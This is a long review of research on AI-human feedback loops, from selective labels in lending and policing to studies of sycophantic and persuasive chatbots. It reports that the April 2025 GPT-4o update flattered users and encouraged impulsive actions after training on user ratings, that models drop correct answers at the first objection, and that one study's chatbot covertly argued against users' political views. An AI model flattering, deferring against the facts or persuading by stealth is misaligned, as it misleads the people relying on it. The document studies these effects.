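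Together, these results imply that training on approval would push a critical model towards agreement, but would give it little reason to agree more than the current default does. In the simple loop model, the bias would settle rather than grow without limit. This is somewhat reassuring, but it assumes that developers train on what people think after using a chatbot for a whole task, when they often use much quicker reactions.

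### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how user ratings were used in the update's training.

OpenAI trains these models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI sets the weight of each one. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

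Adding such a signal can lead training to reward flattery, depending on how much weight the signal gets. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 8 on the developer's main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval has 20% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, even though users' opinions haven't changed and the honest answer still scores higher on the main signal.

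OpenAI's explanation is similar. It believes several changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings were one of these changes, along with work on memory and fresher data. OpenAI said each had looked beneficial on its own. It gave no figures for their separate effects, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from ratings.

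OpenAI's testing before release had a related weakness. The company let a small number of users try the new version and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and how they used it. The results were good, but a model trained to get approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, much as GPT-4 scored better against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway because users seemed to like it.

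The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. User feedback was among the signals it monitored over the weekend, so people's reactions helped correct the problem as well as cause it. In an earlier note, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That may explain why the update went further than users wanted, even though participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment didn't ask for more sycophancy. A quick rating of one pleasant answer measures something different from a choice of which adviser to use next time.

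This is a documented case of one pass through a retraining loop in a product with a huge number of users. The change was unusually visible because it was large and sudden, and the developer noticed it within days. A drift of the same size spread over a year of small updates would be much harder to spot.

Models have changed a great deal since then, but they still give in when users disagree. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a November 2026 report from UNESCO and University College London, in which researchers challenged 15 models on climate questions they had answered correctly. All 15 abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. Tests like this measure the behaviour but don't show whether user ratings still cause it.

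### Why choices alone can hide a bias

Developers cannot always solve the problem by using data on people's choices to identify biased users and give their reactions less weight. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that in some circumstances no amount of this data is enough to identify those users.

In the model, a user repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates, for example ways of studying for a test. Before each choice, the user draws a plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. So they mostly choose what looks best, but sometimes try something they're unsure about. After each result, they update their beliefs correctly based on what they saw, which bias may have distorted.

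In the simplest version, the distortion is the same whatever the user believes. Let *μ* be an option's true success rate, *u* the chance that the user sees a success as a success, and *v* the chance that they see a failure as a success. Then:

perceived success rate = *u* × *μ* + *v* × (1 − *μ*)

Suppose a user recognises every success (*u* = 1) but sees half of all failures as successes (*v* = 0.5):

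| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Failures mistaken for successes | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Perceived success rate | 0.8 | 0.6 |

An unbiased user in a world where the options really succeed 80% and 60% of the time would choose in the same way as the biased user, provided both started with the same beliefs. They would see successes equally often after the same choices and update their beliefs in the same way, so any sequence of choices would be as likely from one user as from the other. An observer who sees only the choices and doesn't know the true success rates therefore can't learn which user is biased, however many rounds they watch. In simulations of up to 800 choices, standard classification methods identified the biased user correctly 50% of the time.

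The result depends on the observer not knowing the outcomes. In a simulation where the observer also saw them, it could tell the users apart. So a developer whose chatbot helps with code, which tests can check, is in a much better position than one whose chatbot gives relationship advice and gets a thumbs-up.

In this example, both users still prefer option A, which is the better one. A bias that affects every option equally makes the gap between them look smaller (0.2 instead of 0.4) but doesn't change which option looks best. A system that only needed to recommend the better option could therefore learn it from either user. A bias that favours whatever the user already believes is more dangerous.

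### The confirmation trap

Biechy and colleagues model confirmation bias by assuming that the more strongly a user expects an option to succeed, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes. Those apparent successes raise the user's confidence, which makes the next failure even easier to miss. The researchers prove that if the user starts out doubting that any alternative is almost perfect, there is some chance they will choose an inferior option forever and perceive a success every time. This lock-in can happen without a sycophantic chatbot.

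One simulation had four options, the best of which succeeded 80% of the time. Over 1,000 rounds, the biased user lost about 17 times as much as an unbiased one, where loss means the expected shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. In another simulation, one option worked 30% of the time and the other 70%. Users who started out very sceptical of the better option got stuck on the worse one in about 79% of runs.

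These rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for real people, because the simulated bias is extreme. In the four-option simulation, a user who expects an option to work two-thirds of the time mistakes 89% of its failures for successes. People do miss evidence against their beliefs, but if a study method let them down on ten tests, few would miss eight or nine of those failures. The theorem is more useful for showing that the trap can exist than for predicting how often people fall into it.

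A system could try to detect this kind of bias by making the user's favoured option fail every time. An unbiased user switches, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that enough forced failures will distinguish the two as reliably as the observer wants, provided the user is already confident enough in the option. In simulations, 16 rounds were enough to distinguish them with high reliability. A version that intervened only when users chose the option themselves took 27 rounds but imposed about 40% fewer failures on unbiased users.

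The bias was even stronger in that comparison. At the start of the test, the biased user would have noticed only about one failure in 3,600, so it isn't surprising that they were easy to identify. The tests also worked for some weaker biases, but as the bias weakens, the two users' choices become more alike and the method eventually fails.

Biechy and colleagues don't know whether choices alone could reveal a confirmation bias, because their impossibility proof covers only a bias that doesn't depend on what the user believes. For that fixed bias, they show that forced failures don't help if the user misses some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success. They haven't established which tests would work when users do mistake failures for successes, as in the example with options A and B.

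There is also no evidence yet from people. A real user who met 16 failures in a row would probably leave, and Biechy and colleagues say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They recommend low-stakes tests that users consent to, with counter-evidence they can check. Even a successful test would show only how someone responds to evidence. A person who keeps choosing an option after several failures may have better reasons for it than the system knows about.

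### Stored memory and personalisation

A memory feature can also adapt a chatbot to one user without retraining, and can extend a conversation loop over weeks. For example, a user mentions that a supplement cures colds, and the software stores this as the user's belief. When the user later asks for a comparison of cold remedies, the stored note becomes part of the input and the answer favours the supplement. *PersistBench* (2026) calls this memory-induced sycophancy, meaning that a stored belief or personal attribute influences an answer that should be neutral and factual.

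Tests suggest that memory can make models more sycophantic. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports experiments with synthetic conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. Across three memory systems and five models, models using memory were more sycophantic than those given the earlier conversation itself. The step that extracts notes from a conversation substantially increased sycophancy. One plausible reason is that a short note keeps the user's belief but leaves out the discussion around it, including any correction the chatbot gave.

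*OP-Bench* (2026) found that turning memory on made replies more deferential, with more affirmations and softening phrases. But the prompt in the memory condition included instructions to act as the user's friend and use the stored information to make the reply personal and engaging, which could account for some of the deference. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

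The effects on people look smaller, at least over a few days. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship topics with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned people to a chatbot that kept summaries of earlier sessions, one that had a profile from an initial survey, or one that had no information about them. People changed how close they felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they thought it was, mainly because they kept using it rather than because it was personalised. Personalisation did have some effect on how people sought advice and shared information.

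The trial is good evidence that people can warm to a chatbot that remembers nothing about them. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, because it compared kinds of personalisation rather than levels of agreement. After a pilot where the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, the researchers also instructed all three versions not to do this. A commercial chatbot with memory might not have that instruction.

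Personalised arguments had a clearer effect on decisions in the stock-ranking experiment. The AI tailored its arguments to the values and demographic details of half the participants, but kept the evidence and recommendation the same. Of the people who got tailored arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. The tailored group also moved further towards the AI's recommended ranking. Matching the AI's conversational style to participants' personalities had no reliable effect on their rankings.

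Personal information made the AI in that experiment more persuasive but not sycophantic, because the researchers had assigned its recommendation without regard to what the participant thought. The stocks were about equally attractive, so moving towards the AI's recommendation wasn't necessarily a mistake. People who got tailored arguments reported feeling more influenced, but they rated the AI no higher for quality, correctness or trustworthiness and were no more willing to use it again. A developer who monitored only ratings and intentions to return would have missed the change in their decisions.

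## Which cases and which users are missing from the record

With selective labels, an outcome is recorded only if an earlier decision let the case through. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that this affects bail as well as lending. Software that predicts how defendants will behave before trial learns from past outcomes, and judges' earlier bail decisions determined which outcomes anyone could observe. People can also be missing from the record because they refuse to join a study or never try the AI.

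### Why a wrong refusal goes uncorrected

Suppose a lender grants loans to any group that its model expects to repay at least 70% of the time:

| Group | True repayment rate | Model's estimate | Decision | What the lender sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | Grant | 80% repay |
| B | 80% | 60% | Refuse | Nothing |
| C | 60% | 80% | Grant | 60% repay |

The model is wrong about B and C by the same amount. The lender can soon correct its estimate for C, because 40% of those borrowers default. It makes no loans to B, so it gets no evidence against the 60% estimate. If a model starts out with random errors in both directions, the lender will tend to correct the optimistic ones and keep the pessimistic ones, so the random errors turn into a bias over time.

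Checking the model against the record won't reveal the problem. Once the lender has stopped lending to C, all its loans go to A, where the model predicts that 80% will repay and 80% do. A real lender scores individuals, so some members of B would get loans and provide evidence. But they would be the applicants the model scored highest, and their results might be of little use in predicting how the rest would repay.

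*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes this cycle for a decision-maker who keeps publishing new models and sees outcomes only for people above the cut-off. The paper calls training on the accepted cases alone a naive solution. In the loan example, it would give the next model plenty of data about A and none about B. Whether the error survived would depend on how the new model made predictions about B, and if it treated B like A, it would happen to be right.

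Simple fairness checks can fail for the same reason. One common check measures what share of the people who would repay actually get a loan. The true share is 100% for A and 0% for B. But a lender that counts only recorded repayments will miss every good customer it turned away, because only people who received a loan could repay it. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that naive solutions don't guarantee fairness over time. Their alternative estimates the missing outcomes with a second model and allows for that model's errors. In partly simulated settings, it did about as well as a system with access to every outcome.

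### What overrides add to the record

Now suppose 1,000 people from B apply, and a loan officer overrides the model for 50 who seem especially promising. Forty-five of them repay, so the record for B shows a repayment rate of 90%. That is too high for B as a whole, because the officer chose well. If 800 of the 1,000 would have repaid, the rate among the other 950 would be 755 out of 950, or about 79%.

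The officer may have noticed something that the application form doesn't ask about, such as a signed contract with a new customer. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses the same problem for judges, who may also see information missing from the data. This missing information makes it hard to compare people with an algorithm. The officer's picks repaid more often than the model's (90% against 80%), but the officer picked 50 people out of 1,000, while the model approved a whole group.

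From the record alone, we can tell only that B's true repayment rate is between 4.5%, if none of the other 950 would have repaid, and 99.5%, if all of them would have. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how the officer chose, such as that applicants with the same recorded details were equally likely to repay whether or not they got a loan.

The 90% figure would probably do less lasting damage than the original 60%. A model that predicted 90% would approve all of B, and the lender would then see that 80% repay. If the true rate were below the cut-off, the lender would lose money but would still learn the true rate.

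### The policing urn

In lending, a low estimate stops the evidence from arriving. In predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers, a high estimate can produce evidence in its own favour. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, built on an earlier simulation by Lum and Isaac and explained the loop with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. One officer covers two areas, A and B:

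1. The urn contains a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B.
2. Each day, the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the matching area.
3. If the officer discovers a crime there, one more ball of that colour goes into the urn.
4. The next day's draw uses the new mix of balls.

The urn is flawed because it counts incidents without adjusting for how many patrols it took to find them. Suppose both areas have the same crime rate, so the officer should split the time evenly. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it can settle at any value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with hundreds of balls, the final share will probably be close to the starting one, whether or not that was right. On average, an early bias neither grows nor fades, which corresponds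 to a gain of 1 in the simple loop model.

When the crime rates differ, the bias grows. Suppose a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. An officer who visits each equally often will find 52.4% of incidents in B, which is also the share of patrols B should get under the paper's goal of matching patrols to crime. But those incidents raise B's share of the balls in the urn, so the officer goes to B more often and finds a still larger share of incidents there. The odds that a new ball is for B are always 1.1 times B's current odds in the urn, and Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share approaches 100%.

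The runaway effect can take a very long time, though. Ignoring luck, an urn that started with ten balls of each colour would need more than 35 years of daily patrols for B's share to reach 60%, and billions of recorded incidents to reach 90%. With a gap in crime rates this small, the starting record and early luck would matter far more in practice than the runaway effect.

The effect is much faster when the gap is larger and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with data from Oakland, California, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every round. They set the starting number of balls from police records and the crime rates from estimates of drug use. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents, 609, with a randomly chosen area that had 7. Estimated drug use was much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, so the first area should have received 61%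 of the patrols. Within 1,000 simulated days, it was getting nearly all of them.

In simulations, PredPol, a commercial predictive policing program, failed in a less regular way than the urn. Its predictions varied wildly between runs and didn't settle at the right rates.

Crimes that residents report make a big difference, because they enter the record no matter where the officer goes. If reported and discovered incidents have equal weight, the paper's formula gives B a final share of about 53.6% in the 10% and 11% example, close to the correct 52.4%. For the two Oakland areas, it gives about 66% instead of 61%. These figures are based on the assumption that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues point to considerable evidence that they don't. Their remedy, which discards more discovered incidents from heavily patrolled areas, also relies on the recorded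 rates matching the true ones.

### How many human labels keep a loop in check

Reported crimes limit the policing loop because they don't depend on where the system sends officers. Human labels can do the same for a model that trains partly on its own output. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto suppose that each round adds *m* new examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the current model. They prove that, however many rounds follow:

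total amplification ≤ (*m* + *k*) / *m* × *δ*

Here *δ* is the model's error level, the most its bias can differ from the bias in its training labels. If *m* = 100 and *k* = 900, the multiplier is 1,000 / 100 = 10, so the bias of a model with an error level of 1 percentage point can drift at most 10 points from that of the original human labels. If *m* and *k* were both 500, the limit would be 2 points.

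Once the model's bias reaches 10 points, it stays there. The 90% of new labels that come from the model carry a bias of 10 points and the 10% that come from humans carry none, so the average is 9. Training adds 1 point, which brings the model back to 10. In the simple loop model, this is a gain of 0.9 and a push of 1 point. Without any human labels, the gain would be 1 and the bias would grow without limit.

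The formula assumes that the human labels are independent of the model, which they often aren't. If the 100 people saw the model's suggestions and adopted 60% of its bias, the gain would rise from 0.9 to 0.96 and the bias could reach 25 points. A developer who counted those labels as human would expect a limit of 10 points.

A bound also gives no protection when the error level is high. In the face experiment, the network turned a 3-point bias into a 15-point one, so its error level was at least 12 points. A bound of 10 times that level would be at least 120 points, well above the maximum possible bias of 50.

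Taori and Hashimoto's experiments show both situations. In one, half the images in the true distribution were dogs. When the model supplied 80% of new labels, the share of images it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 points over many rounds, and when it supplied 50%, the share rose by 0.3 points. In another, models labelled people in pictures of activities where 70% of the human labels were female. The first model already used the label "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when most new labels came from the model and 95% when half did. Most of the rise above the human labels therefore came from the first round of training, and repeated retraining added a smaller amount.

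In a third experiment, language models finished sentences using beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. The original text averaged 0.1 quotation marks per passage. The first model produced 2.5, and retraining raised the average to 5.7, more than the bound allowed. This doesn't contradict the proof, which assumes that a model's bias stays close to the bias in its training data, because beam search doesn't meet that condition. A developer therefore has to check the condition before relying on the bound.

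### When real people correct the model

The people in these calculations label examples with a fixed level of bias and never react to the model. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) measured how real people respond to suggestions of different quality. They asked 1,408 people to solve ten knapsack problems each, choosing items to get the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Participants saw a model's suggested solution, and the researchers could compare every answer with the best possible one.

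A model that learns from people's answers will start the next round at a higher level if people improve on its suggestions, and at a lower level if they make them worse. People improved on the suggestions at many levels of model quality. Sühr and colleagues estimate that, with repeated retraining, the model's solutions would settle at about 92% of the best possible value. People sometimes submitted a solution worse than the model's, although comparing the two was fairly easy. Paying people for good performance didn't help, just as it didn't in the experiment on checking emissions figures.

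This is encouraging evidence about the human part of the loop, but the 92% is an extrapolation that assumes each new model reproduces people's answers perfectly. It therefore leaves out the amplification that Taori and Hashimoto study. Participants also answered every problem, so no cases were missing. Anyone can add up the value of a knapsack solution, but a company whose model learns from doctors' diagnoses may see only how well the model agrees with the doctors. That agreement can improve while the model and the doctors both get worse.

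### Developers who won't work without AI

Researchers who study AI can lose cases in a similar way. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe how this happened at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In early 2025, METR had found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers slower. It began a second experiment that August, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and for each task METR randomly decided whether they could use AI.

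The estimates from METR (2026) are changes in the time a task took when AI was allowed, so negative numbers mean that AI saved time:

| Experiment | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than these estimates. More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours alone. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

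Random assignment can't fix this, because developers choose which tasks to submit before the tasks are assigned. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 20% of the total time. If the developer submits only the six tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the experiment will correctly show that AI saved no time on them.

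Some tasks were also lost after random assignment. Developers were sometimes less likely to finish a task when they had to work without AI, and one developer finished none of their no-AI tasks. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was.

A blogger's reanalysis gives a rough idea of how much the missing tasks could matter. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI saved 6% of developers' time across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. If half of all the relevant tasks and developers were missing and resembled those with high gains, the overall saving would be about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured AI, but even these may underestimate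 the savings on the missing tasks, since the developer who avoided 20-hour tasks described a saving of 90%.

Surveys have a different selection problem. In a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and people who used AI more reported larger gains. If heavier users were also more likely to respond, the survey would exaggerate the benefit, while the experiment probably understates it. Self-reports can also be inaccurate. In the early 2025 experiment, developers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.

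METR has since run a pilot in which everyone got the same task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that METR randomly assigned people to one of two AI models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning models run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't pick the task, and nobody had to work without AI. But the pilot compared two AI models on one task, so it can't show how much faster people are with AI than without it.

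### Chess players who analyse their wins

Developers who gained a lot from AI tended to leave METR's experiment. On the free chess website Lichess, the players who chose to use AI were often those who would have improved anyway. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied about 52,000 people on the site. After a game, players can ask a very strong chess program to show how good each move was and what the best move would have been. The site doesn't show who asked for a review, so the researchers used about 400,000 games against bots, where the human player almost certainly made the request.

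Players asked for a review after 21% of their wins and 11% of their losses. They lost 57% of their games, but these rates imply that about 60% of the games they reviewed were wins. Stronger players were more willing to look at their losses. The training data for a chess tutor built from these requests would therefore contain too many wins, and the mistakes in it would come disproportionately from stronger players.

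In a simple analysis that followed the same players over time, those who had reviewed more losses played slightly better, and those who had reviewed more wins played slightly worse. The two cancelled out, so reviews had no overall association with performance. Riedl and Bogert write that apparent learning gains disappear once they account for motivation, but this describes only the gains from reviewing losses.

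To separate the effect of reviews from players' motivation, the study used two factors that should change how likely a player is to get a review: whether the player had used the feature before, and how many games other people had analysed that day, a number that drops when the service is down. After this adjustment, the estimated effect of reviews on later play was zero for both wins and losses.

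The adjustment assumes that neither factor is related to improvement in any other way. That seems doubtful for the first factor, because keen players probably discover the feature sooner, so I would treat the zero as uncertain. The data also don't show how carefully anyone studied a review, so I can't rule out that careful study helps.

Riedl and Bogert also conclude that access to AI widens the gap between strong and weak players. The gain associated with reviews was about 75% larger for players of above-average skill, but that comparison doesn't adjust for motivation. If reviews have no effect on learning, the gap might have widened just as much without them.

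They have better evidence that the AI reduced the variety of play. They compared the opening moves people used just before and just after 42 updates to the site. Variety fell after updates that involved the analysis feature and rose after the others. When players converge on the same openings, the record contains fewer games with other openings for a later model to learn from.

### Why comparing users with non-users fails

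People who use AI may differ from those who don't in ways that affect their results. The difference between the two groups therefore has two parts:

users' average − non-users' average = AI's effect on users + the difference there would have been without AI

The second part is selection bias, which can go in either direction. In one hypothetical example, an AI tutor has no effect. There are 100 keen players, who improve by 10 points, and 100 casual players, who improve by 2. The tutor's users are 80 of the keen players and 20 of the casual ones, so users improve by 8.4 points on average and non-users by 3.6.

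In another invented case, the AI really helps, but people turn to it when they are stuck. They solve 40% of hard problems and 90% of easy ones alone, and AI adds 10 percentage points to both. They use it for 80 of 100 hard problems and 20 of 100 easy ones:

| | With AI | Without AI | Apparent effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor used mostly by keen players | +8.4 points | +3.6 points | +4.8 points | 0 |
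| AI used mostly for hard problems | 60% solved | 80% solved | −20 points | +10 points |

More data won't remove the bias in either case. Worse, a company that believed the second comparison might stop offering AI for hard problems. It would then record no more hard problems solved with AI, the cases that could have shown its mistake.

Randomly choosing who gets AI removes the second part of the difference, at least among people who agree to take part. When that isn't possible, researchers can use the timing of adoption. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms that began using AI coding tools at different times. They compared changes in work at firms that had just adopted the tools with changes over the same period at firms that hadn't yet adopted them. This cancels out lasting differences between the firms, such as having better programmers. Coding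 productivity rose, but the gains didn't fully carry through to software output. With AI agents, this was because the code took longer to review and more of it needed revision.

The firms still chose when to adopt. If many adopted just as they started a big project, some of the extra coding would have happened anyway.

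## What happens over weeks, months and model generations

Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or less, which is too short to show whether a bias keeps growing. A longer study can show this best if it follows the same people, assigns the AI at random and measures what they decide without its help. If the participants change from week to week, a change in who takes part can look like a change in judgement. Random assignment rules out self-selection, and only unaided decisions show what people have learned. Of the studies below, only the shortest meet all three conditions for decisions that have a right answer.

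### Learning to read lung scans

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, taught 576 medical trainees to tell benign lung nodules from cancerous ones. After a one-hour lecture, the trainees attended a 25-minute workshop on ten cases and then diagnosed 30 CT scans. The AI outlined each nodule, estimated the probability of cancer and listed measurements such as volume. It classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly decided who had the AI in the workshop and who had it during diagnosis:

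| AI in the workshop | AI during diagnosis | Scans classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% |

The second row measures learning, because these trainees diagnosed the scans on their own. They were 3.2 points more accurate than trainees who never had the AI (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.3).

In a second experiment, with 240 other trainees, one group used the AI for the first 15 scans and then worked without it. They got 87.7% of the last 15 right, compared with 77.8% for those who worked alone throughout. That is a surprisingly large gain from 15 scans, and it put their score above the AI's own 83% across all 30. The last 15 may have been easier, so I would want to see the result replicated.

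By contrast, Vicente and Matute's participants kept making an AI's error after the AI was gone. But their AI was always wrong about one kind of sample, while the trainees' AI was more accurate than they were.

Training with the AI also made people's remaining errors slightly more alike. If three people are each right 71% of the time and err independently, a majority of them will be right about 80% of the time. Simulated committees of three trainees who had the AI in the workshop were right 73% of the time, because the members tended to misread the same scans. They fell 6.4 points short of the rate expected from independent errors, compared with 5.1 points for trainees who never had the AI. In the second experiment, however, using the AI on the first 15 scans halved the shortfall on the last 15, from 5.2 points to 2.6. A model retrained on pooled labels would learn these shared errors.

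Brief help from AI can also leave people worse off. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments in which people did worse and gave up sooner once they had to work alone again. In one experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers directly, and these problems were concentrated in that group. Because they chose to use it that way, the habit may not have caused the problems, although they had done about as well as the others on a test beforehand.

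### Three weeks of agreeable advice

In the five-day trial of personalised chatbots by Akbulut and colleagues, people became slightly more likely to follow the chatbot's advice from session to session, whether or not it had information about them. The effects of a single conversation can also last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short discussions made people judge wrongdoing more leniently or more harshly, and that these shifts were somewhat larger two weeks later.

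Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report the best test of whether the effect of sycophancy grows over time in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none, and followed them for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day.

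Over the three weeks, the certainty of people who used the sycophantic chatbot stayed flat or fell slightly. They were no more certain than people who used the neutral chatbot, and no less humble about what they knew. If each conversation had added to the effect of the last, certainty should have risen.

The sycophantic chatbot did change whom people wanted to ask about personal problems. Most still preferred friends and family, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than among people who used the neutral chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also a little less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent just as much time with other people. The weaker preference for friends and family could matter for a conversation loop, because a friend who disagrees can interrupt it.

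The chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations. Only the user could carry a belief from one session to the next, so the trial doesn't show what happens when the chatbot stores it too.

### A month of checking the news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested whether people who check news with an AI get better at spotting fakes on their own. They recruited 105 people and analysed the 67 who completed three sessions over four weeks and passed the attention checks. In each session, people judged four news pictures with headlines, discussed them with GPT-4o, judged them again, and then judged new ones alone.

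The AI helped a lot while it was there. It raised accuracy by 22 points in the first session, 15 in the second and 26 in the third. People's unaided accuracy did not improve:

| Unaided judgements | Change in accuracy, week 0 to week 4 |
|---|---|
| At the start of a session, before using the AI | −6.8 points (not statistically significant) |
| On new items, straight after using the AI | −15.3 points (statistically significant) |

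The second decline came almost entirely from fake items, and people stayed about as good at recognising real news. The paper suggests that short-term dependence or tiredness caused the 8.5-point gap between the two declines. But the gap may not be real, because its margin of error is roughly 12 points, judging from the uncertainty of each estimate.

A bigger problem is that everyone used the AI. Without a comparison group that didn't, the cause of the decline is hard to identify, as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also points out. People may have been bored by the third session, or the later fakes may have been harder, since the researchers spread 49 items across the sessions. The study is decent evidence that a month of these conversations doesn't teach people to spot fakes, but much weaker evidence that it makes them worse at it.

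Rani and colleagues also counted phrases such as "you're right" in the conversations as signs of agreement. Agreement with the AI rose to 28.5% in the last session, from a first-session figure that is 20.9% in the results section but 23.0% in the discussion, so the increase was either 7.6 or 5.5 points. Neither increase is good evidence of automation bias, because the researchers had removed the six items that the AI got wrong in testing, which made it sensible to agree with the AI more often.

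### A month of personal conversations

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked at whether using AI for support makes people choose it again. In two short experiments, people recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other.

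Among the 944 people in the analysis, only those who had chosen the AI rated it above the human. A language model graded the AI's messages as about equally empathetic in both groups. So ratings from people who choose AI support would overstate how good people in general find it, which is another case of self-selection.

Shi and colleagues' participant counts show that about 68% of those who talked to the AI had wanted it beforehand. After the chat, 70.1% of this group said they would choose an AI next time. Among those who talked to a human, the share who wanted an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Most of the shift in these experiments therefore seems to have been towards people, although Shi and colleagues conclude that using AI makes people more willing to choose it again.

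The month-long experiment, which the researchers ran with OpenAI, gives better evidence of a shift towards AI. They analysed 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the experiment, people said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human. They could say yes to both.

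| Topic of the conversations | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Everyone used AI, and only the topic was assigned at random. This still rules out some explanations, since getting used to ChatGPT should have affected the non-personal group too.

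However, the groups already differed at the start by 11 points in willingness to choose AI, which is more than chance would usually produce in groups of about 330. The analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, so different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. The differences in AI preference remained after the researchers adjusted for starting preferences. The study measured stated preferences, not where people went for support or the quality of their judgment.

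### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

A chatbot could also push users in one direction a little at a time. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to different versions of it. For eight weeks, one version argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation, while the others behaved normally.

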